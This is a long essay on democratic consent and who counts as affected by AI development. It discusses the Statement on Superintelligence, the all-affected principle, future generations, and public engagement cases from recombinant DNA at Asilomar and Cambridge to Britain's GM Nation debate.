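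Explicit consent means people actually say yes. Collecting it from everyone seems impossible, and future generations can't give it at all. People also need to understand what they are agreeing to, which is difficult when even scientists are deeply uncertain.

Implied consent is inferred from behaviour. If people already accept a technology of similar risk, a government might infer that they accept geoengineering too. Wong objects that this inference needs an objective measure of risk and assumes that people's values stay the same across settings. It also gives power to the experts who compare the risks. The inference would be at least as weak for AI, because using a chatbot to write letters doesn't mean accepting a chance of extinction.

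Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for instance if they were fully rational. Porter and Gibbons use it when they appeal to what people would choose without knowing their place in society. Hypothetical consent is easy to apply because nobody has to be asked, but this is also its flaw. If the conditions are fair, their fairness may be the whole justification, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. People with different ideas of a good life may also not accept the same conditions. An AI executive could sincerely believe that any rational person would accept a 2% risk in exchange for a cure for cancer, but many rational people would disagree.

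Wong argues that the choice among these models depends on a person's view of democracy. People who want citizens to take part directly will tend to demand explicit consent, while supporters of representative government may be satisfied if people would accept the institutions that decide. He doesn't say which view is right. If he is correct, appealing to consent can't settle the dispute between direct participation and elected government, because each side already has its own idea of what counts as consent.

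### From consent to democracy

Häggström's position is close to the second side's. He concludes that individual informed consent suits medicine better than engineering on this scale, but he thinks the companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before they go ahead. By this he means elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. He favours strict regulation, first in the United States and soon afterwards through binding international agreements.

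This requirement is much weaker than the one in the taxi example, where one passenger's refusal was enough. A majority could accept the risk on behalf of a minority that rejected it, and an American majority could accept it for people in Peru. Requiring two-thirds or nine-tenths would protect more dissenters, but no principle determines which fraction to require.

The consent argument still supports a different default. At present, a company may train whatever it likes if Congress does nothing. If collective consent were necessary, the company would have to wait until the public had agreed, and the project couldn't start while the legislature was deadlocked.

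Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, reach a similar position by criticizing the academic study of existential risk. They argue that a small, wealthy and mostly like-minded group founded the field and built its own values into it. Some of the field's best-known definitions count a permanent failure to reach advanced technology as an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of peaceful, low-technology life would fall in the same category as extinction. Cremer and Kemp also ask who "we" are in the philosopher Toby Ord's claim that if "we" steer humanity to safety, there will be time to think.

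They give three reasons for judging extreme risks democratically. First, the survival of humanity is a shared project, so anyone who wants to exclude some people from it needs a compelling argument. Second, they expect diverse groups to make better decisions, citing a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which varied problem-solvers outperform more able but similar ones. Third, democracy can hold back dangerous plans, since voters are unlikely to tolerate ones that would kill many of them.

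The second reason is the weakest here because Hong and Page's problem-solvers all agree on what counts as a better answer, whereas people disagree about how much danger to accept for a faster cure. The evidence that giving the public a say curbs risk-taking is better but mixed. Cremer and Kemp note that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, and that the nuclear threat made the United States less democratic by leaving the president able to launch an attack alone. They also mention complaints that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Such caution can protect people from dangerous technologies, but it can also deprive them of safe ones.

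Cremer and Kemp would put policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then wait for a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them, because those citizens will bear the risk.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* turned this idea into a public demand. It calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that such development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, the public could refuse a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe, perhaps because it would make human work worthless.

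The early signatories varied widely in profession and politics. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015 signatures, or about one for every 60,000 people on Earth.

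Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, said that no AI developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and that the institute had. Its poll, however, was of Americans, 64% of whom wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety. The Statement leaves the boundary problem open because it doesn't specify which public must approve, how strongly, or who would measure that approval.

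Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, raised a more practical objection. He argued that any workable version of the ban would look much less attractive than the Statement, because enforcing it could require a global body with nearly unchecked power. He also couldn't see how researchers would show that superintelligence was safe if the ban stopped the research they needed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reports the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

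Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour restrictions are far easier to implement. Another respondent pointed out that countries already ban unsafe technologies without a central world power. These replies justify stating a goal before working out the details, but Ball's question about research is still a good one. A ban would have to distinguish work on controlling powerful models from work on making them more powerful, and the two often overlap.

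Ball also doesn't expect superintelligence to be powerful enough to wipe out humanity, according to *What if superintelligence is just weak*, which disputes his view. If he is right, the argument for universal consent rests on a false premise, and superintelligence becomes a matter for ordinary regulation.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Probably none has. Regulators approve medicines and aircraft without first checking that the public wants them. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, argues that this case should be treated differently because the developers themselves say the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

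In 2025 Mowshowitz thought a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. The institute's demands soon became more immediate. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asks every country to halt work on AI that improves itself and to license AI systems before companies develop them. That week 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, urges governments to invest in ways of checking computer hardware, so that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with a future agreement. That would answer part of Ball's worry, since two governments can inspect each other without creating a world authority.

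### The people who would lose from waiting

A ban would impose losses too. Patients whom an AI system might have cured in time haven't agreed to wait, and neither have people who might die in a pandemic or nuclear war that advanced AI could have helped prevent. If nobody may be endangered without their consent, and waiting also counts as endangering them, then the rule forbids both building and waiting. One of them has to happen, so universal consent can't be required for both.

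Defenders of consent can reply that a company creates the danger from its own model, whereas a company that holds back fails to rescue people from a danger it didn't create. Most people think creating a danger needs more justification. But this defence fits a company's voluntary restraint better than a government ban, which stops willing developers from offering a treatment to willing patients.

The loss also depends on how long the wait is. Suppose other dangers have a 10% chance of destroying civilization over a century, spread evenly. Even if AI would have removed all of that risk, a ten-year delay exposes people to only about one percentage point of it. The delay would make survival more likely if ten years of safety research cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, but less likely if it cut the risk only from 2% to 1.5%. So two people with the same principles could disagree about waiting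 because one starts from a much lower estimate of the danger from AI.

Cremer and Kemp doubt the stronger claim that giving up further technological progress would doom humanity. They cite a best guess of 0 to 0.05% per century for extinction from natural causes, so even the top of that range is a fortieth of Aaronson's 2%. They also see no reason people couldn't develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes without developing every dangerous technology. Their reply is weaker for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which people already know how to cause.

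The best argument for making delay the default is that a society that waits can change its mind later. But delay is irreversible for the patients who die in the meantime, and they have as good a claim to be asked as anyone else exposed to the risk.

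## Who is affected by an AI system used worldwide

Elected governments already have lists of voters, but giving a say to everyone affected by an AI system requires first finding out who they are, which is hard when the system is used worldwide. Writers on AI often don't address this difficulty. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), for example, describes an approach in which everyone affected by a model's values, "directly or indirectly", decides what those values should be. Taken literally, "indirectly" could cover nearly anyone.

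### A circle

Suppose a company has enough computing power to train only one of two models this year. One would translate legal documents and put translators out of work, and the other would run laboratory tests and put lab technicians out of work. The company promises to let the people affected decide. If only the translators vote, they will choose the laboratory model, and the people affected will be the technicians, who had no vote. If only the technicians vote, the same will happen to the translators.

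Robert Goodin, who argued that the all-affected principle implies a worldwide electorate, raised this problem in 2007. He argued that a rule enfranchising the people actually affected by a decision is incoherent, because it can't identify them "until after that very decision has been decided" (quoted in Fung). *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* (2024) adds that listing the possible decisions in advance doesn't help much, because the list settles some of what the vote was supposed to settle.

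Goodin's solution is to include everyone the decision could possibly affect. In the example, both translators and technicians would vote. But the company could also use its computers to forecast floods in Bangladesh or search for a malaria vaccine, so the people those uses could help would get a vote too. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that the list never ends, because anyone who spends a dollar or an hour on one thing could have spent it on something else, which gives everybody a possible interest in every decision. Goodin accepts that, in principle, democracy should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

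He knows that nobody could organize this, and offers it as an ideal for real institutions to approach. In *Global democracy*, Goodin (2010) notes that people dismiss even a popularly elected second chamber of the United Nations as unrealistic, but replies that mass voting also came late to individual democracies.

Lagerspetz's more basic complaint is that people were drawn to the all-affected principle as a way to decide an electorate's boundaries, and in Goodin's version the ideal electorate has none. That version also doesn't identify the next best electorate. If the whole world can't vote on an AI model, it doesn't follow that the United States should, since whatever makes a world vote impractical may count against a national one too. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* makes the related criticism that once everyone is included in every decision, the argument no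 longer depends on who is affected, and someone who believed only that all human beings count equally would reach the same result.

Goodin argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random. Their votes would cancel out and leave the decision to the people who care. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 people who are affected and a million who aren't. A million random votes would cancel only roughly, typically leaving one side ahead by several hundred votes or more. Even if the 1,000 all agreed, they would lose about one time in six. If they split 600 to 400, the choice of the 400 would win about 42% of the time.

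Random voting is also a generous assumption. If the million leaned against the 1,000 by just 50.1% to 49.9%, their lead of 2,000 votes would defeat the minority even if all 1,000 voted together. Lagerspetz points out that real outsiders often vote from prejudice or from mistaken ideas of their own interests. An electorate can therefore be too large as well as too small, and it would be too large in a worldwide vote on how Kenyan hospitals use AI.

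### Having something at stake

Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, breaks the circle without including everybody. In his view, a choice affects people if some of the options would leave them better off than others. He uses this definition to answer David Miller, who had raised the circularity problem with a case like this one:

| | Group X | Group Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
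| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |

Miller compares each policy with the situation beforehand. Policy 2 leaves group Y where it was, so Y seems to be affected only if policy 1 wins, and nobody knows whether to include Y until the vote is over. Arrhenius compares the policies with each other. Group Y has 10 points at stake whichever policy wins, so it belongs in the electorate from the start. For the same reason, translators and technicians both belong in the company's electorate, while people in Bangladesh belong only if the company is considering a flood model. When effects are uncertain, Arrhenius would adjust people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake, which would leave most people with little or no influence over most decisions.

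This definition needs a theory of which effects count. A person might be upset by what strangers ask a chatbot in private, but that shouldn't give him any power over their conversations. Arrhenius discusses similar "nosy preferences" about other people's reading and sex lives. He also suggests treating the all-subjected principle as a version of the all-affected one in which only legal effects count. On that reading, people who favour elected governments and people who favour a wider public disagree partly about which effects count.

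Whelan objects that a vote on who may vote would require an earlier vote on who may take part in it, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that finding out who is affected requires an investigation, not a vote. Similarly, a utilitarian believes that right actions maximize well-being, but doesn't use that principle to work out what well-being is. This answers the logical objection, but the practical worry remains, because someone has to carry out the investigation, and Arrhenius expects reasonable people to disagree about which effects are relevant.

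Arrhenius's definition also depends on the list of options. Millions of people have much at stake in whether a company releases a model at all, but hardly anyone does if the only choice is between releasing it on Monday or Friday. A company could therefore reduce the number of people who count as affected by asking a narrower question. Arrhenius counts control over the agenda as a form of influence, so a full version of his theory would need a rule for who writes the list.

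In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) suggests giving a say to everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. If this rule also applied to companies, a developer couldn't exclude people by leaving "don't release it" off its list of options, because it has the authority and ability to hold a model back. The rule might bring some people in Bangladesh back in, since the company could train a flood model if it wanted to. That is a drawback, but the rule still excludes everyone whose connection to the company is only imaginable.

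Fung avoids the circle differently, by allowing boundaries to change. He imagines two neighbouring towns that govern themselves without harming each other. If one starts building power plants that send toxins over the border, the other town's residents gain a claim to influence its decisions. His rule gives people influence over an organization that "regularly or deeply" affects their important interests. Applying it doesn't require predicting any single vote, because an organization's past decisions show whom it tends to affect. The rule suits a company that releases new models every few months, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe, which would have no earlier examples to learn from.

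### From the training data to the job interview

A general-purpose model begins to affect people during training, when it learns from books, articles and web pages. Nearly everyone who has published something online may have contributed. *The Right to AI* (2025) treats producing this data as one of four grounds for having a say, along with democratic legitimacy, social justice and people's independence in forming their own beliefs. The effect on someone who once posted a recipe is tiny. Professional writers have more to lose, and they have exerted influence mainly through the courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of roughly half a million books, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement compensated the rights holders but gave them no influence over later models.

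Data workers label examples and rate a model's answers, often for contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. There are far fewer of them than eventual users of the model, but the work can affect them much more. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home at most about $2 an hour. Because a contractor employs them, they can bargain over pay only with the contractor, which doesn't decide what the model is for.

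The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. People living nearby may get noise and higher bills as well as tax revenue. Permit hearings and local votes give them unusually strong influence over the building, but none over what the company trains inside it.

Users are the largest group with a direct connection to the model. OpenAI alone reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Most gain or lose a little convenience, though someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice has much more at stake. Users can complain, switch to another product or stop using AI, and companies study what users want because users bring in money.

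People usually have none of these options when others use AI to judge them. *The Right to AI* mentions AI's influence on loans and university admissions. The best recent evidence on decisions by American state governments comes from *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and included interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. It examined whether a person could learn that AI had influenced a decision, challenge the decision and get it corrected.

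In North Carolina, an official framework tells agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right, so a benefits claimant whom an agency forgot to notify couldn't use it to demand an explanation. Procedures for challenging and correcting the use of AI are still only advisory. Gaikwad and colleagues found that federal protections had changed. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to give notice and let people opt out, and provided for human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but removed the notice and the opt-out, which makes the right of appeal less useful to people who don't know that AI was involved.

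The study shows that a government can keep a good inventory of its AI systems while the people those systems assess remain unable to act on that information. It covers written rules, mostly in one state, so it doesn't show how often people lose benefits because of AI, or how many use the older appeal procedures that apply with or without it.

An AI system used worldwide can affect workers whether or not they use it. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that about one worker in four has an occupation where generative AI could do some of the tasks. The share was 34% in rich countries and 11% in the poorest. Only 3.3% of workers were in the most exposed category, and the organization expected most jobs to change rather than disappear. Some workers can influence how their own employer introduces AI, through a union or a works council. Freelancers usually can't, and no employer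 controls how its competitors use AI.

Misuse and accidents can affect people with no other connection to the model, such as the police in Philadelphia who received a false homicide tip. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes giving the public a way to report problems collectively once a system is in use. One rejected rental applicant may blame bad luck, but 500 similar reports about the same screening software would suggest a fault. Collective reporting could give victims some influence, provided the company had to respond.

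Among these groups, those with more at stake rarely have more influence. AI companies aren't unusual in this. Fung describes a survey in which leaders of international charities said they should be accountable to the people they help, among others, but that in practice they answered mainly to donors and board members.

### Why a dam or a drug is easier

With some technologies, it is fairly clear who is affected, even when governments ignore those people. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen. Arrhenius notes that all of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of the plant. Its residents were clearly among those an accident would harm. The Danes could lobby, but they had hardly any democratic influence over where Sweden put the plant, how it was maintained or when it closed.

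Engineers can map the valley that a dam will flood. A drug reaches more places, but regulators approve it for particular conditions, and doctors know which patients they have given it to. There is no comparable map or list for an AI model. Copying it costs almost nothing, and once its weights are public, the developer can't recall them. The same model can draft a letter, screen a tenant and help write malicious software, so nobody can tell from its purpose whom it will affect.

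Other companies build developers' models into their own products. A landlord may buy a screening service that relies on a model from a developer he has never heard of. The developer and a tenant rejected through the service don't know about each other. If a software update caused the rejection, the landlord, the screening company or the developer might be responsible, and each could blame the others.

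The model may also change after release. Its developer updates it, businesses give it new instructions, and people who have its weights can retrain it. People a company consults in January may be commenting on a system that no longer exists by July. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* argues that the people running an AI system can't fully understand how it behaves without hearing from those who have interacted with it. If so, asking people once before a release isn't enough.

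It is hard to name the individuals an AI model will affect, but the groups are often foreseeable. A company releasing a model that translates well can expect some translators to lose work, even if it can't say which ones. It could consult a sample of translators before the release, much as a pollster interviews a few thousand voters to learn about millions. But it can't sample the people affected by a use nobody foresaw, and a general-purpose model is likely to have many such uses.

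### Three boundaries for one release

Theorists have suggested several ways to keep the public for a decision from growing too large. One is to count only weighty interests, as Warren does. Another is to include everyone whose stake exceeds a threshold, and a third is to create a separate public for each decision. Applying all three to the same hypothetical AI release shows how much they differ.

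Suppose losing one's life counts as 1,000,000 points, losing an occupation as 50,000, losing a job offer as 5,000, and gaining a year's use of a chatbot as 20. A person's stake is the loss or gain multiplied by its probability. The release would give 100 million people the chatbot. But 300,000 translators would each face a 10% chance of losing their occupation, and two million job applicants would each face a 4% chance of losing an offer because of faulty screening software. Everyone alive would face a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe caused by the model.

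| Group | People | Stake of each | Weighty interests | Threshold of 100 points | Separate publics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 100 million | 20 | Excluded | Excluded | A say over the chatbot's features |
| Job applicants | 2 million | 200 | Included | Included | A say over the screening software |
| Translators | 300,000 | 5,000 | Included | Included | A say over how agencies adopt the model |
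| Everyone, because of the catastrophe | 8 billion | 50 | Included | Excluded | A say over the acceptable risk |

Under Warren's rule, whether people should have a say depends on the kind of interest they have at stake. He counts food, shelter, education and security, but not missing a new film because other people took the seats. The rule would clearly cover a livelihood but not a slightly better chatbot. The 1 in 20,000 risk of death gives all eight billion people a claim. Warren makes claims stronger when the effect is larger, so each translator would have a much stronger claim than a person who faces only the small risk of catastrophe. His rule therefore includes everyone but gives most people little influence.

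The threshold produces a public of at most 2.3 million people, which is far easier to consult. But the size of that public depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If the estimate rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000, everyone's stake from that danger rises from 50 points to 200, and the public grows from 2.3 million to eight billion. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of four.

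The people affected by an AI system could be divided into separate publics, one for each use of the system. Job applicants could help decide how employers use screening software without consulting a chatbot user in another country, and a translator who was also looking for a job would belong to two publics. *To democratize or not to democratize AI?* (2024) similarly argues that the boundaries of participation should depend on the immediate context, the kind of decision and the people involved. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* recommends starting with existing organizations, because researchers can study what they do and whom they affect.

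This works well for decisions about how to use a model but badly for the release itself, which the company either approves or doesn't. If the translators' public wants a delay and the users' public doesn't, someone still has to choose between them. Starting with existing organizations may also preserve old injustices, as that chapter acknowledges, because some groups have no organization to join. Warren would answer that people should create one. He cites the Paris climate agreement as a step towards a body that could act on a problem no government controlled.

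It seems best to use separate publics wherever a decision can be split, and to apply the test of weighty interests to the rest. Most decisions about AI would then go to fairly small groups, though a decision that risked a catastrophe would still concern nearly everyone.

### Children and people not yet born

About 2.4 billion people, nearly three in ten, are under 18. They will live with the results of today's decisions about AI for longer than most adults, but almost none of them can vote. Their interests are still easier to represent than their lack of a vote suggests, because they are alive now and AI already affects them. A parent or an official can speak for a young child, and a 15-year-old can describe how a chatbot is affecting her schoolwork. A child who is 12 now will reach voting age in most countries within about six years, and can then vote against politicians who ignored her.

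People who don't exist yet are a much harder case. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö presents an argument against the all-affected principle, which says that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. Political decisions affect future people, who can't take part, so the principle must be wrong, or at least utopian. He says that including only the people who can take part is a poor compromise because it may bias the decision in their favour, and that it might be better to include nobody if the people with the most at stake are absent.

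Lagerspetz answers that the principle applies only to people who can act politically. A parliament may appoint someone to speak for the interests of future generations, and this may lead to better decisions. But people who don't exist yet can't choose their representative or dismiss one who serves them badly, so this isn't participation.

Tännsjö argues that political decisions don't affect distant generations at all. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries, nobody alive would have been born under a different policy. Suppose governments let companies race to build AI, and life in 2400 is poorer as a result. The people living then couldn't complain that the race had made them worse off, provided their lives were still worth living, because they wouldn't have existed without it.

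Tännsjö still thinks that some choices about the distant future are wrong. Careless disposal of nuclear waste is one, though he thinks it wrongs no one in particular. Voters should therefore treat the distant future as a moral question, which they can get right or wrong, rather than add up the interests of those affected. His argument has less force for the near future. If misaligned AI killed everyone in 2030, nearly all the victims would be people alive today, who have a claim under the all-affected principle whether or not future generations do.

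Other philosophers would let proxies vote for future people. In a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), Arrhenius imagines giving each possible future person a "guardian angel" who votes for whatever is best for that person. Votes are allotted in proportion to the stakes. The result depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

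If guardians cast votes for possible future people in proportion to how good their lives would be, a policy can win by leading to a very large population. Suppose one policy leads to a future of a billion people with excellent lives, worth 50 points each, and another leads to 100 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living, worth 1 point each. The guardians cast 50 billion votes for the first policy and 100 billion for the second. Even if all eight billion people alive today added five votes each to the first, it would lose by 100 billion to 90 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the idea that the larger, barely happy population is better. Arrhenius notes that this result could count against giving future people guardians, or could be a new reason to accept the repugnant conclusion.

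If existing can't be better or worse than never existing, people who would exist under only one of the policies have nothing at stake, and their guardians would have no reason to prefer either policy. The living and the few future people who would exist in any case would then decide nearly everything. So the influence of future generations could range from overwhelming to almost none, depending on a question philosophers haven't settled.

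Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, argues that a democracy doesn't have to include future generations to be legitimate. He allows that proxies might be able to include them in ordinary decisions, but he argues that legitimacy also requires that people can determine the rules of the political system itself. Future generations can't do this because they don't exist yet, so they can't change the rules under which proxies speak for them.

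That seems a good reason to prefer a duty over a vote. A legislature could require an AI regulator to publish its best assessment of a model's long-term effects, and critics could check the assessment for errors. Nobody could check a proxy's vote this way. Supporters of faster AI and supporters of a pause could both claim to speak for trillions of people who will never live if the technology is delayed or goes wrong.

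## Public debate on genetic engineering before its use

Several governments have already given people a say over a new technology, so there is some evidence of what happens when they do. In three cases from genetic engineering, debate came before widespread use: laboratory experiments in the 1970s, genetically modified (GM) crops in Britain in 2003, and a fertility treatment that the British Parliament allowed in 2015.

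### The scientists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. In July 1974 a committee he led asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the danger better.

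Scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. Berg chose the final list of about 150 participants, about 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. Nearly all were researchers, though a few lawyers spoke. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the conference ended.

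Science for the People, a left-wing group that included several molecular biologists, sent an open letter. The group doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the technique wisely by themselves, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had more influence. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The lawyers warned that the public would insist on a say in any case. According to Fredrickson, this warning made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

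When a British bacteriologist asked the members of one working group which of them had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. The organizers wrote a statement overnight, and the next morning all but four or five participants appeared to accept it in a show of hands. One of those who refused said he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. The statement allowed most experiments to resume with safeguards that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, but it postponed the most dangerous ones.

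A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The pause had lasted about seven months. The people who would have to follow the rules had in effect written them, but the rules were strict enough that some researchers now needed expensive facilities that few universities had.

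### The residents of Cambridge

The NIH's later guidelines ranked laboratories by security from P1 to P4, the most secure. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in crowded Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the laboratory in a local newspaper's classified section. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how an exposé in June alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often picked fights with Harvard, to the plan. He called public hearings. In July, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the danger.

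James Sullivan, the city manager, explained how he chose the board in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976). He decided against a mix of supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because they were the ones in dispute and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't made up their minds. So he picked residents, including a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor, and an infectious disease doctor. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. The board wasn't perfectly neutral, since one member, the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People.

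Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, but could only advise the health commissioner. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

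In their report, the members said "philosophical issues" about genetic engineering were beyond their task. But they insisted that scientists shouldn't weigh the risks and benefits among themselves. They thought a lay board had avoided the "empathy factor", meaning scientists' worry about colleagues who might lose funding or leave if the city banned their work.

On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0, with Vellucci in favour, to adopt almost all the board's advice. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned experiments that required stricter containment than P3. It required laboratories to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics, report unusual illnesses among workers and try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include technical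 staff and an outsider approved by the city. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratory. Several of these rules protected technicians and neighbours, who had no representatives at Asilomar.

The board would rank no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, because officials kept the right to decide. But it shaped the law more than many bodies with stronger formal powers. An advisory panel can evidently have great influence when the people it advises need an answer and have the authority to act on it.

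The council kept extending the moratorium until the ordinance passed, so the moratorium too lasted about seven months. David Baltimore of MIT, an organizer of Asilomar, complained that Cambridge prohibited work the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. Walter Gilbert, who would soon win a Nobel Prize, took important experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory to avoid delay.

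Scheffler argues that the rules later helped the city. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for its American laboratory, partly because "the battle […] has been fought" there while neighbouring towns remained unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up on a site in Somerville after residents objected, met protests in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. But both firms' founders also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules may have mattered less than the location. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that strict local rules didn't drive the industry away.

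In 1978 the city repealed the rules by mistake, and by the following year the committee meant to enforce them had lost too many members to function. The error came to light when Biogen asked about permission to open its laboratory.

### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government held a far larger debate, about whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Trust in official scientific advice had fallen after the mad cow disease epidemic of the 1990s, and activists had attacked fields where the government was testing GM crops. An advisory commission recommended a public debate before any decision. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, promised to listen to what people said but did not commit to following it.

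Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), the debate's official evaluators, report on it in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*. An independent board with members from both sides ran the debate for six weeks that summer. The board wanted the public to decide what the debate was about, so it first held nine workshops to find out which questions people asked. Later it heard from the public in several ways, and the evaluators ran their own survey.

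| Source of opinions | People | How they came to take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 600 open meetings | About 20,000 | Anyone could attend |
| Questionnaires, on paper and online | 36,553 | Anyone could fill one in |
| Ten discussion groups | 77 | The organizers recruited a cross-section of the public |
| Survey after the debate | 1,363 | Pollsters interviewed a representative sample |

The questionnaire responses were overwhelmingly negative. According to results reprinted by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, 2% would accept them in any circumstances, and 86% were unhappy to eat GM food.

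However, these people had chosen to take part, and people with strong views are more likely to fill in a form or attend an evening meeting. Someone from the Consumers' Association estimated, in notes also on GMWatch, that about 60% of the audience at the Birmingham meeting were campaigners, farmers, scientists, company representatives, journalists and officials. Collecting more responses doesn't correct this bias. If 36% of a population oppose something, and opponents are twice as likely as everyone else to return a form, about 53% of the forms will come from opponents, whether people return 300 or 300,000.

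The survey found a much less hostile public. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 54%, because people can oppose GM food without wanting farmers never to grow it. But the evaluators also asked their sample the debate's questions, and concluded that the debate's participants were more negative than the public, or at least less positive.

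The open debate had exaggerated the strength of British opposition to GM crops, but opponents still outnumbered supporters in the survey by nearly three to one. 85% of people thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health.

The organizers recruited 77 people who weren't already active on the issue and gave them two weeks between meetings to read, talk and keep a diary. Many who began undecided turned against GM food, according to GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*. The board concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they learned more. If so, the self-selected participants' views may have been close to what the public would have thought after studying the question, even though they differed from what it thought at the time.

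The evidence for this is weak. The group had only 77 people, and the board acknowledged in its own report that most of them relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties, without checking those accounts. Still, the survey isn't obviously a better guide to policy, since 60% of respondents said they weren't well informed about GM food. A survey and a discussion group measure different things, and the government hadn't said which it wanted to know.

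Rowe and colleagues judged the debate by standards they had mostly set in advance, including whether participants were representative, whether the task was clear and whether the results affected policy. People who attended the main meetings enjoyed them and generally thought them fair. But the organizers had too little time and money, and held the first workshop before they gave the evaluators a final list of aims. The evaluators worked without pay. They found that the debate had only minor influence, and that the government later set its policy on other grounds with no clear input from the results.

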